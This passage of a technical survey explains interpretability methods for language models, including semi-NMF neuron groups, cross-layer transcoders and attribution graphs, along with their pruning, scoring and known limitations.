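Both amounts start at 0.5. The first step changes them to 0.67 and 0.61, and the second to 0.79 and 0.72. They both approach 1, where both factors equal 1 and further steps leave the amounts unchanged.

An amount of exactly zero stays at zero whatever factor multiplies it. Most amounts in a k-means clustering are zero, so Ding and colleagues add 0.2 to every entry before using one as a starting point. Shafran and colleagues compared random starts with k-means and another standard method and found little difference in feature quality.

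Ding and colleagues proved that neither update can increase the squared error. The procedure therefore settles, but possibly at a local minimum, where small changes don't reduce the error even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

The scale of a feature's amounts is arbitrary at first, because doubling them all and halving the feature's neuron weights leaves ZY unchanged. To fix the scale, Shafran and colleagues rescale each feature's amounts after each round so that, taken over all tokens, they form a vector of length 1. They rescale the feature's column of Z to compensate. Feature 1 has amounts (1, 0, 1), a vector of length 1.41, so its amounts become (0.71, 0, 0.71) and z₁ grows by a factor of 1.41. We can then compare a feature's amounts between tokens, but comparing the amounts of two different features means little unless we also consider how large their neuron weights are.

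### Limiting the neurons in a feature

Regression gives almost every neuron some weight in every feature. To get groups small enough to study, Shafran and colleagues keep only the largest 1% of weights in each column of Z by absolute value and set the rest to zero. They repeat this at every training step so that the remaining weights can adjust to the loss of the others. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons per layer, so each feature contains at most 92. For the smaller GPT-2, they keep 5%.

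Deleting weights can raise the error, so the proof that the error never rises doesn't apply once this step is included. The rule also ranks neurons by how active they are, regardless of how strongly they write to the residual stream. A neuron with a large activation and a tiny output vector can therefore displace one that has more effect on the residual stream.

The choice of 1% has some experimental support. Shafran and colleagues tried 1%, 5% and 10% on Llama 3.1 8B. In all five layers tested, 1% gave the highest scores for steering text towards a feature's concept while keeping it fluent. The results for detecting concepts are less clear. Shafran and colleagues call 1% the best setting for this too, but detection scores were higher at 10% than at 1% in four of six layers, by margins much smaller than the variation between features.

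This sparsity differs from that of a sparse autoencoder, which limits the number of features per token. Requiring the amounts to be nonnegative does little by itself to limit that number. Across seven data sets, Ding and colleagues found that between 82% and 99.9% of the amounts from semi-NMF were nonzero, even after they counted very small amounts as zero. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* and *DUNE* (2026), which used semi-NMF as a baseline for a new method, therefore added an L1 penalty on the amounts, as in the original SAEs. Shafran and colleagues did not add this penalty, so a single token may contain small amounts of many features, even though each feature has a short list of neurons.

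SNMF as Shafran and colleagues use it does not penalise active features, so it lacks the incentive that produces absorption in SAEs. They did not test whether absorption happens anyway. A small number of features could still encourage merging, because there may be fewer features than concepts to represent.

### Carrying a neuron group into the residual stream

The direction that a feature z writes to the residual stream is the weighted sum of its neurons' output directions:

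f = W_V z = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + z₃v₃ + …

In this formula, z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the entries of a single feature. If the three neurons in the example write the directions v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and v₃ = (1, 1) to a two-dimensional stream, feature 1 writes 2v₁ − v₃ = (1, −1) and feature 2 writes v₂ + v₃ = (1, 2). Token 3 contains one unit of each feature, which adds up to (2, 1). This matches the layer's actual output for that token, 2v₁ + v₂.

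The two calculations agree because W_V is a linear map, so the amounts found for the neurons apply unchanged to the layer's output. However, they split that output into different parts. Neuron 3 contributes nothing to the output for token 3, yet it appears in the directions of both features, where its effects cancel. A list of a feature's neurons therefore describes a pattern across the group, and individual neurons may be inactive on a token that contains the feature.

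To label features in later layers, Shafran and colleagues multiplied f by the model's final output matrix and used the vocabulary items that f promoted or suppressed most. In early layers, they used the text that activated the feature.

SAE features have no such list of neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, looked for the neuron whose activity best matched each feature. For 82% of features, the best match had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and a manual check of some of these pairs found almost no similarity in meaning. Most SAE features therefore do not correspond to single neurons, but small groups of neurons might match them better. SNMF defines its features as groups of neurons that are active together, though these neurons do not necessarily work together.

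### The coefficient matrix and new text

The coefficient matrix, Y, connects each feature to the tokens that shaped it. In the example, feature 1 has the amounts (1, 0, 1), so it comes from tokens 1 and 3. For a real feature, researchers sort the tokens by amount and read the passages with the largest amounts. One feature in Llama 3.1 8B had its largest amounts on "resonates", "resonating" and "resonate". Another, which GPT-4o-mini labelled "historical documentation", came from passages about stone carvings, preserved narratives and texts in dusty archives.

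An SAE needs a separate run of its encoder to produce such a list, but SNMF produces one during fitting. The formula for Z computes the neuron weights from the amounts in Y, so tokens with larger amounts influence the feature more.

But Y has columns only for the tokens in the original table. SNMF has no encoder to compute amounts for a new sentence, so researchers have to score new tokens another way. Shafran and colleagues use cosine similarity, the dot product of a feature and a token's activations divided by the product of their lengths. This is quick, but it scores each feature without accounting for the others. A new token with activations (2, 1, 0) contains one unit each of features 1 and 2, but its similarity is 0.80 to feature 1 and 0.32 to feature 2. A token with activations (2, 0, −1) contains no feature 2, but its similarity to feature 2 is −0.32 rather than 0.

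A slower method holds the features fixed and searches for the nonnegative amounts that best rebuild the new activations:

y = the nonnegative amounts that minimise ‖a − Zy‖²

For (2, 1, 0) the answer is 1 and 1, because the search considers both features together. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* scores new images this way, with an added L1 penalty. An SAE's encoder approximates this kind of search in one pass, and running the search itself for every token takes more compute. *DUNE* takes a third approach and pairs the fitted features with a fixed encoder, so it can evaluate semi-NMF in the same way as SAEs.

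None of these methods adds features. If a concept never appeared in the original text, no feature may group the neurons active for it, and the fit will either approximate its activations with the existing features or leave them in the reconstruction error.

### Merging features into broader ones

The columns of Z are themselves vectors of neuron weights, so we can factorise them again. Write Z₀ and Y₀ for the original result. Approximating Z₀ with a smaller number of broader features gives

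Z₀ ≈ Z₁Y₁

and therefore A ≈ Z₁Y₁Y₀

Y₁ gives the amount of each broad feature in each narrow one. Shafran and colleagues repeated the factorisation with 400, 200, 100 and finally 50 features, then adjusted all the matrices together by gradient descent to bring their product closer to A. Multiplying the coefficient matrices gives the amount of each of the broadest features in each token, and they used the tokens with the largest amounts to label the features at every level.

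A broad feature mainly keeps the neurons that narrower features share. For example, suppose the Monday feature has weights (3, 1, 0) on three neurons and the Tuesday feature has (3, 0, 1). If a single broad feature has to represent both equally, the best choice is their average, (3, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps the full weight on the shared neuron and halves the weights on the other two. If the broad feature can use only one neuron, it keeps the shared one and becomes (3, 0, 0).

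Shafran and colleagues ran the procedure on GPT-2 Small with sentences about units of time, because earlier research had found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. Features for individual days merged into features for the middle and the end of the week, which in turn merged into one for days in general. The "weekend" feature was strongest on Saturday, Sunday and the word "weekend". In a broader collection of sentences, they found similar trees for dining and music, and another that joined features with similar grammar but different meanings. They picked these examples by hand.

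Recursive SNMF produces the reverse of feature splitting in SAEs. It also produces the links between levels as part of the calculation, whereas researchers studying splitting usually train two SAEs and then match their features. The nested blocks of a Matryoshka SAE don't record which specific feature belongs to which general one.

Shafran and colleagues argue that splitting may reflect how the model itself combines neurons, rather than being only a product of SAE training. The trees alone can't establish this, because fitting 400 features into 200 forces some to merge whatever the model does. The argument therefore depends on what happens when researchers activate the neurons in question.

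### The weekday neurons

Shafran and colleagues marked the strongest neurons of each day-of-the-week feature, then counted how many neurons each pair shared. All seven features shared a core set of neurons. Saturday and Sunday overlapped more with each other than with the working days, and none of the seven overlapped much with randomly chosen features.

They then prompted GPT-2 Large with "I think that" and amplified either the neurons common to all seven days or the neurons exclusive to one day. The table shows how this changed the logits of the day names.

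| Neurons amplified | Change for that day | Changes for the other six days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |

Amplifying the shared neurons raised all seven days, by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying a day's exclusive neurons always raised that day, and it lowered the other days in 40 of 42 cases. The two exceptions were Thursday's neurons, which raised Wednesday by 0.6, and Saturday's, which raised Sunday by 0.7. Both involve neighbouring days, as the circular arrangement would predict, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion.

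Tuesday's neurons barely promote Tuesday and work mainly by suppressing the other days. This can be enough to favour Tuesday when the shared neurons are also active. If the effects added up, amplifying both groups would raise Tuesday by 6.2 and the next-highest day, Friday, by 3.6. Shafran and colleagues didn't test the combination, and later layers may make the combined effect differ from the sum.

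The pattern is consistent with the layer first marking a word as a day and then narrowing down which one. However, it comes from one prompt and one old model, and the published figures cover only the names of days. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so a rise of 5 for all weekdays matters only if the logits of other words rose less. A comparison with random groups of neurons of the same size would also help show how unusual these effects are.

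### Do broad features cover the narrow ones?

Shafran and colleagues ran a larger experiment to test whether amplifying a broad feature, or parent, has the same effects as amplifying its narrower children. They started with 50 common nouns, such as "car", and looked up their parts and members in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge. A language model wrote sentences about each, 873 in total. The researchers factorised the activations into 500 features, the children, and then into 200, the parents. They counted a narrow feature as a parent's child if it supplied at least 2.5% of the parent's total weight.

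They amplified each feature separately on 20 prompts and noted which tokens' logits rose most. Coverage is the share of the children's top ten tokens that also appear among the parent's top 50. In Llama 3.1 8B, average coverage was 0.46 for 93 parents, compared with 0.05 for random pairings. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.37 for 67 parents, compared with 0.00 for random pairings.

Shafran and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the hierarchies belong to the layer's activations and aren't an artefact of SNMF. The comparison with random pairs shows that the links are far from arbitrary, but the method would produce some coverage by itself. A parent is roughly a blend of its children's neuron weights, and because W_V is linear, the direction it writes is roughly the same blend of the children's directions. Amplifying the parent should therefore promote some of the same tokens as its children,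 even if the model never uses the parent as a unit. A stricter control would build parents from unrelated children, which would keep the blending and remove only the shared meaning.

The children promoted almost entirely different tokens, with an average overlap of about 1%. This is surprising after the weekday experiment, where the shared neurons strongly raised all seven day names, because siblings should promote many of the same tokens if most families of features have such a core. The weekdays may be an unusually clear case, and many of the other parents may collect separate effects without a strong common one.

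### Editing models and other ways to group neurons

Knowing a feature's neurons also makes it possible to edit the weights behind it. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) tried to erase concepts such as Harry Potter from two small chat models. One of their methods finds SNMF features for the concept and removes the corresponding directions from the MLP weights in several layers. Gemma-2-2B-it still answered 43.7% of multiple-choice questions about the erased concepts correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 43.8%, where guessing would give 25%. An established method based on SAE features did better, reducing accuracy to 32.9% and 36.9%.

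Suslik and colleagues suspected that much of the remaining knowledge was in the token embeddings, which MLP edits leave alone. They factorised these too, with a variant that allows amounts of either sign and keeps only the largest 1% of token amounts for each feature. The limit now applies to how many tokens share a feature, instead of how many neurons form it. The edit then subtracts the unwanted features from each token's embedding e:

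new e = e − δ × (y₁z₁ + y₂z₂ + …)

The sum runs over the features that match the concept, and δ sets the strength of the edit. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, so the edit can use the amounts in the table without scoring new text.

Combining the two edits lowered accuracy on the erased concepts to 37.7% for Gemma and 29.1% for Llama. It also made the knowledge harder to restore. After further training on a few paragraphs about the concept, Llama's accuracy reached 35%, compared with 70% to 76% for earlier methods. The gain over SNMF alone is evidence that editing the embeddings helps, but weaker evidence about whether SNMF had found the right neurons in the MLP layers.

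*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* groups neurons using attributions instead of factorising activations. Attributions estimate how much each neuron contributed to the model's output on a given prompt. Across millions of prompts, the method links neurons that repeatedly contribute to the output on the same prompts, then divides the resulting network into groups with a standard community-detection algorithm. It would tend to leave out a neuron that is highly active but has no influence on the output, whereas an SNMF feature can include one.

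Its test is also stricter than amplifying a feature. A group of neurons counts as sufficient for a prompt if the model's predictions stay largely the same when researchers keep that group and ablate all other MLP neurons in the same layers. The groups were sufficient for a substantial fraction of prompts, but many prompts remained unexplained, either because the search missed the relevant neurons or because no small group is sufficient.

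## How cross-layer transcoders trace computation across layers

Researchers can't read circuits directly off the weights of two SAEs when an MLP sits between them. A transcoder avoids this problem by using the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but trained to approximate the MLP's output from its input.

### Predicting an MLP instead of describing its output

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In its simplest form a transcoder computes

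a = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

MLP(h) ≈ W_dec a + b_dec

where h is the stream vector that enters the block and a lists the feature amounts. Training minimises the squared error of the prediction plus an L1 penalty on the amounts.

In the earlier example, a neuron with a bias of −1 received 0.6 from each of two features, A and C, and was active only when both were present. Suppose a transcoder has a feature B that does the same job. When both A and C are present, B's score before the ReLU is −1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 0.2. A contributes 0.6 to B's score whether or not C is present, because the nonlinearity is now inside B and acts once, on the sum. Between two SAEs, the nonlinearity is spread over many neurons. Dunefsky and colleagues argue that circuits traced through all those neurons either grow too large to study or mix up what a feature does in general with what it does on one input.

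Transcoders separate the part of one feature's effect on another that depends on the text from the part that doesn't. An earlier feature A's contribution to a later feature B's pre-activation score is A's activation on the current token, which depends on the text, times the dot product of A's decoder vector with B's encoder vector, which is the same for all text. Transcoders seem to give up little for this separation, since those that Dunefsky and colleagues trained did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and ease of interpretation.

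### One feature that writes to many layers

This kind of transcoder covers a single layer, so tracing a whole model takes one for each layer, and the same concept then tends to turn up in many of them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" to an 18-layer research model called 18L, the per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. One likely cause is that residual stream vectors tend to grow longer from layer to layer. Each block rescales its input, so a concept written early becomes weaker relative to newer information unless later layers write it again.

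A CLT can represent all this rewriting as one feature, which has a separate decoder direction for its own layer's MLP output and for each later one:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + W_dec(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here x(ℓ) is the stream at layer ℓ and ŷ(ℓ) is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. 18L has no MLP in its lowest layer, so its CLT has 17 layers, with 17 encoder matrices and 153 decoder matrices. Training a CLT takes a lot of compute because it has so many matrices.

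All layers train together on one loss:

loss = ‖ŷ(1) − y(1)‖² + ‖ŷ(2) − y(2)‖² + … + λ × (sum over all features of tanh(c × D × a))

The first terms compare each predicted MLP output with the real one, y. In the penalty, a is a feature's amount and D is the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its decoder directions. Because the penalty includes D, the CLT can't lower the penalty by shrinking amounts and lengthening directions, as an unconstrained SAE can.

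The tanh function rises steeply from zero and then levels off at 1. With c and D both equal to 1, activations of 0.1, 1 and 3 give penalties of 0.10, 0.76 and 0.995. Beyond that point, stronger activation adds almost nothing to the penalty, so strongly active features should shrink less than they would under an L1 penalty.

The penalty also encourages merging features across layers. Suppose four features at four layers each write a direction of length 1 with an amount of 1. Their total penalty is 4 × 0.76 ≈ 3.05. A single CLT feature that writes the same four directions has D = 2 and a penalty of only 0.96.

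Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on 18L and up to 30 million on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for 18L had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 active features per token. Haiku, the more capable model, was harder to describe, with an error of 21.7% and 235 active features. Some features wrote mainly to one or a few layers, others wrote strongly through to the final layer, and most fell in between.

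### Replacing the MLPs

Once a CLT is trained, researchers can replace the outputs of the model's MLPs with the CLT's predictions. In the resulting replacement model, attention works as before, but every MLP output is a sum of features.

To test the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues randomly sampled passages and kept those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to exclude trivial continuations. With the largest CLT, the replacement model for 18L had the same top prediction as the original on 50% of them. Replacement models built from per-layer transcoders matched it less often. The test is demanding because the encoders were trained on the original model's residual stream but here read one that the CLT has altered, and small errors in early layers grow in later ones. However, Barez and colleagues point out that the test used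 a small model and short passages resembling the CLT's training data. Agreement on the top token is also a coarse measure, since two models with nearly identical probabilities can still rank different tokens first.

A replacement model whose output differs from the original's half the time is unreliable for explaining any particular answer, so researchers build a *local* replacement model for a single prompt. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) make the three substitutions this requires in an image generator. They record the attention weights from the original run and keep them fixed, along with the numbers by which each normalisation step divides. They also replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the transcoder's error on this input, stored as a constant.

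The local model's outputs match the original model's exactly. At the lowest layer, the transcoder reads the original stream vector, and its prediction plus the stored error equals the original MLP output by definition. The next layer therefore also receives the original stream vector. Its attention block applies the original weights, and the stored error is again added to its transcoder's prediction, so the match continues up to the logits.

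The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right. A CLT with no features would also match, because the stored errors would then contain every MLP output in full. The local model and the original can also respond differently to the same change. Suppose an MLP outputs 5 along some direction, the features predict 4 and the stored error is 1. If we change the input so that the true output falls to 2 and the features predict 3, the local model gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. Ameisen and colleagues compare this with a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but becomes less accurate away from it. They use perturbation experiments to check the mechanisms they propose.

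### How the edges are calculated

An *attribution graph* describes the local replacement model on one prompt. It has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features (one node for each feature at each token position), reconstruction errors and output logits. An edge gives the direct contribution of one node to another.

A target feature's score is the dot product of its encoder template e with the residual stream at its layer. As with an SAE feature, this score splits into one term for each earlier block. A cross-layer transcoder further splits each MLP's term into contributions from its features and an error term. If attention patterns and normalisation are frozen, the rest of the calculation is linear, so every source has its own term.

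Suppose that a source feature reads at layer 5 and a target reads the same token at layer 7. The source writes direction d(5) at layer 5 and d(6) at layer 6. Its later writing comes too late, because the target reads the stream before the MLP at layer 7 adds its output. If the source's activation is 3 and the two dot products with the target's template are 0.4 and 0.1, then

edge = 3 × (d(5)·e + d(6)·e) = 3 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 1.5

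If a target feature receives 1.5 from a source feature, 0.5 from the token's embedding, 0.3 from an error node and −0.2 from another feature, its score is the sum, 2.1. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1, its activation is also 2.1. Without the source, the score would be 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the activation would fall to 0. Removing an edge of 1.5 therefore lowers the activation by 2.1. The edges divide up the target's score, but because of the threshold they don't give the exact effect of removing a source.

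A source on an earlier token can reach the target only through attention. If a head gives that token a weight of 0.5, and the direction it copies across has a dot product of 0.8 with the target's template, this route contributes 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The full edge adds up every such route, including routes through several heads:

edge = a × (d(5)ᵀ J(5) e + d(6)ᵀ J(6) e + …)

The matrix J(5) summarises all the ways the frozen attention heads and the residual stream carry a vector from the source's position at layer 5 to the target. Software finds all of a target's incoming edges with a single backward pass that treats the MLP outputs as constants. Holding these outputs constant restricts each edge to direct influence, so if the source also acts through a third feature, that influence appears as a path of two edges.

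### Pruning and scoring the graph

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, and most of them barely affect the answer. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of its target's incoming edges, so that each node's inputs sum to 1. With these shares in a table A, the influence of every node on every other along all paths is

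B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on.

In a small example graph, a logit receives 3 from feature F and −1 from an error node, while F receives 2 from an embedding and 2 from a second error node. By absolute value, the logit's inputs have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and F's have 0.5 each. The embedding's influence on the logit is the product of the shares along its path, 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The second error node has the same influence, and the first has 0.25. Because the method ignores signs, the score measures how much a node matters, not whether it raises or lowers the logit. Two strong paths that cancel each other would both count as important.

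Pruning ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80% of the total influence. It then keeps the edges that account for 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

Two scores measure how much of a graph the features explain. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that starts at embeddings rather than errors, which is 0.375 in the example. *Completeness* is more lenient. It is the average share of each node's inputs that comes from something other than errors, weighted by the node's influence. In the example, the shares are 0.75 for the logit and 0.5 for F, and the weighted average is 0.64. For another acronym prompt, the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

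The completeness and replacement scores both give full credit to influence that travels from an embedding to the output through attention alone, without passing through the transcoder. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 for CLTs that left 20% to 30% of the variance in MLP outputs unexplained, so a CLT can score well on both without reconstructing those outputs accurately.

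The clearest advantage of CLTs shows up in these measures. Ameisen and colleagues publish some example graphs from 18L, comparing a CLT with per-layer transcoders that have the same total number of features:

| Measure | Example prompt | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average path length | Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen: | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | Examiner interviews are available via | 0.80 | 0.78 |
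| Replacement score | Examiner interviews are available via | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and the per-layer transcoders have almost the same completeness scores but very different replacement scores, and path length may account for most of the difference. If non-error nodes supplied 80% of the inputs at every step, 60% of the influence would still be traceable after the CLT's 2.3 steps. At 78% per step, 40% would be traceable after the per-layer transcoders' 3.7 steps. This calculation is rough because the path lengths come from a different prompt, but it suggests that the CLT explains each node about as well as the per-layer transcoders do and scores higher because its paths are shorter. Across 260 prompts, moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved these scores more than any other change Ameisen and colleagues made, and adding features brought large but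 diminishing gains.

Researchers can get a small graph by training a sparser transcoder or by pruning the graph afterwards, but Lindsey and colleagues found that combining the two works best. They suggest training with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning.

### Reading the acronym graph

Ameisen and colleagues introduce the method with a prompt that names an invented organisation. The model 18L completed the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", which is a single token for this model.

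The pruned graph has three main paths, one from each of the words Digital, Analytics and Group. Features for each word promote features for writing its first letter in the right place, with D first, A second and G third. These promote features for "DAG" as a whole, which raise that token's logit. Other features, active inside acronyms and after an initial N, also promote "DAG". A direct edge, passing only through attention heads, also connects each word to the logit.

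The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

The graph is much messier than the description above. For example, three features are active on "Digital", and they respond to different spellings and contexts of the word. Only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merge them by hand into a *supernode*, a group of nodes that play the same role on a given prompt. They try to choose nodes that promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction. A supernode may include polysemantic features. In the graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, one feature in a supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name.

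Grouping features into supernodes partly makes up for feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no CLT feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the CLT grew. A larger CLT captures more of the computation but leaves more features to group, and grouping by hand is slow and subjective. Splitting also makes graphs harder to compare, because different features from the same family may be active on different prompts.

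### From one prompt to general rules

An attribution graph describes a single run, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not, by itself, how it adds numbers in general. The transcoder's weights can help us generalise because part of every edge is the same for all prompts. In the worked example, this part is the sum of the two dot products, 0.5. This *virtual weight* applies whenever both features are active on the same token.

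Interference makes virtual weights hard to read. Millions of features share one stream, so almost every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, many of the very largest positive weights in 18L joined features that were never active on the same token. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by how strongly the source tends to be active when the target is:

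adjusted weight = virtual weight × average(a_source × a_target) / average(a_target)

Two features that are never active together now get an adjusted weight of zero. For a feature that promotes names of games, this adjustment removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones such as Ultimate frisbee. But it also removes connections that matter. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their adjusted weight is zero.

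Virtual weights are easier to read on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. In the graph for 36 + 59, one group of paths computes the last digit, and others estimate the sum with varying precision. Together they give 95. One important feature is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. The researchers call such features lookup tables.

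Intermediate features of this sort are unavoidable, because neither the model nor the CLT can form a feature for "the sum is 5" in a single step. In a single step, a feature's score on the equals sign, before its activation function, is one contribution from the first number plus one from the second. The score for 1 + 4 plus the score for 2 + 3 must therefore equal the score for 1 + 3 plus the score for 2 + 4. If the first two scores are both positive, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature would also be active on a sum of 4 or 6.

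The steps in the graph may not be the best description of how the model works. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. A graph made of lookup tables doesn't show the helix, because transcoders are trained to reproduce vectors and not to preserve their geometry.

### Other transcoder designs

CLTs have also outperformed per-layer transcoders outside Anthropic, but their advantage is smaller than the example graphs suggest. Lindsey and colleagues trained several designs on GPT-2 with roughly equal parameter counts. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, even with a quarter as many features, but the per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

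Two designs aim for the same benefit with less compute. A *skip transcoder* adds a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its predicted output, which can carry earlier features forward. Skip transcoders reconstructed MLP outputs better than ordinary transcoders, but on GPT-2 their replacement scores were mostly no better. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the linear path also carries earlier errors forward. On Llama 3.2 1B, skip transcoders had some advantage over ordinary ones, though less than a CLT did. An *incremental CLT* lets features from different layers share decoders. It did about as well as per-layer transcoders, and about as well as a full CLT with the linear path added.

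Training for accurate output did not improve the replacement score either. Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned a set of skip transcoders to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. Draye and colleagues tried to optimise the replacement score directly and found training unstable and noisy. Researchers still train on reconstruction error because it is the best proxy they have for the replacement score.

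The case for CLTs is weaker for image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares the two types on ViT-B/32, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. Classification accuracy was very similar with either type. Both stayed close to the original model when they replaced only late layers, but fell well short when they replaced all layers at all positions. According to the paper, CLTs are still preferable because they show explicitly what each layer contributes to later ones.

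### Attention

Freezing attention makes the edges easy to calculate but leaves out part of the explanation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", language models usually predict "Sally" next, and researchers know how very small models do this. An early attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Sally" contains the information that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", a later head attends to that position and copies the name from it.

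When Ameisen and colleagues traced this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph had edges from "Sally" features to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote that word. The graph shows that the name came from earlier in the text, but not why the model attended there. Older methods could explain this case, so the graph is in one respect less informative than they are.

The gap can hide the main reasoning. For example, Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer to a feature active on the text after "(B)", but doesn't explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct. In a separate investigation, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to mark correct options, and interventions showed that these play a crucial role. They could only conjecture how attention uses them.

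In principle, features can explain attention too. A head's attention score from one token to another is x₂ᵀ W x₁, where x₂ and x₁ are the stream vectors at the two tokens and W combines two of the head's matrices. If we write both vectors as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features. In the Sally example, one important pair might be "this token is Aunt" at the current position and "the previous token was Aunt" at the earlier one. If these features had amounts of 2 and 3, and the pair had a fixed weight of 0.5, the pair would add 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

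Attention is hard to explain this way because there are so many feature pairs. With a hundred active features at each position, one head has 10,000 pairs for a single pair of tokens. Several heads may also perform one function together, so no head can be understood alone. And because attention to a position depends on its score relative to the others, a full explanation has to cover why the other positions scored lower.

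In 2025, Kamath and co-authors at Anthropic extended attribution graphs to attention by using interactions between features. Lindsey and colleagues reported that nobody had yet reproduced the extension on open models. In 2026, Draye and colleagues still froze attention in their software and listed tracing it as an important next step.

### Error nodes

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards stops when it reaches one. The graph explains less of the model's computation on a prompt when more of the influence on the output comes from error nodes.

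The worst case that Ameisen and colleagues describe is a request for malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Refusal features were active just before the answer, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the graph could not show what in the request had triggered the refusal. The CLT was trained on little text of this kind, so it predicted the MLP outputs badly. This is a serious limitation for safety work, where the prompts that matter are often unusual.

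Larger CLTs reduce the errors but have not removed them, and Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes still block the important paths in many graphs. Researchers can at least tell from the size of an error how much of the computation they are missing, but they get no such signal when a feature's label is wrong. Even for addition, where they could check every possible input, Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled several features when they relied on example passages alone.

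### Inactive features

An inactive feature has no outgoing edges, so it doesn't appear in the graph. But the model's answer sometimes depends on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model invents an answer therefore requires explaining why those features were inactive.

Comparing two prompts can reveal such features. Ameisen and colleagues used questions about Michael Jordan and about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and studied the features active on at least one of the two prompts. This works if the researcher already suspects what kind of feature is missing.

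Edges can be calculated even for inactive features. Mazur and colleagues point out that a feature's incoming edges add up to its score before the activation function, and that this score exists even when the feature is off. Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives 2 from the form of the question and −3 from "Michael Jordan" features. Its score is −1, and the edges show that the "Michael Jordan" features kept it off. How to choose which of the millions of inactive features to examine remains unsolved.

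### Where researchers have used the method

Few studies have applied CLTs since 2025. Apart from the open replications, Barez and colleagues list a study of how GPT-2 compares numbers and another of how models represent several languages.

The GPT-2 study used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. Lindsey and colleagues report that some CLT features apply only to a narrow range of inputs. One is active when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers and suppresses smaller ones. Others promote large numbers whatever the input, which is often wrong but better than chance. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help. An earlier study of the same task had found a somewhat different mechanism. The narrow features probably result partly from training for sparsity, and graphs for many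 different years might give a more general picture.

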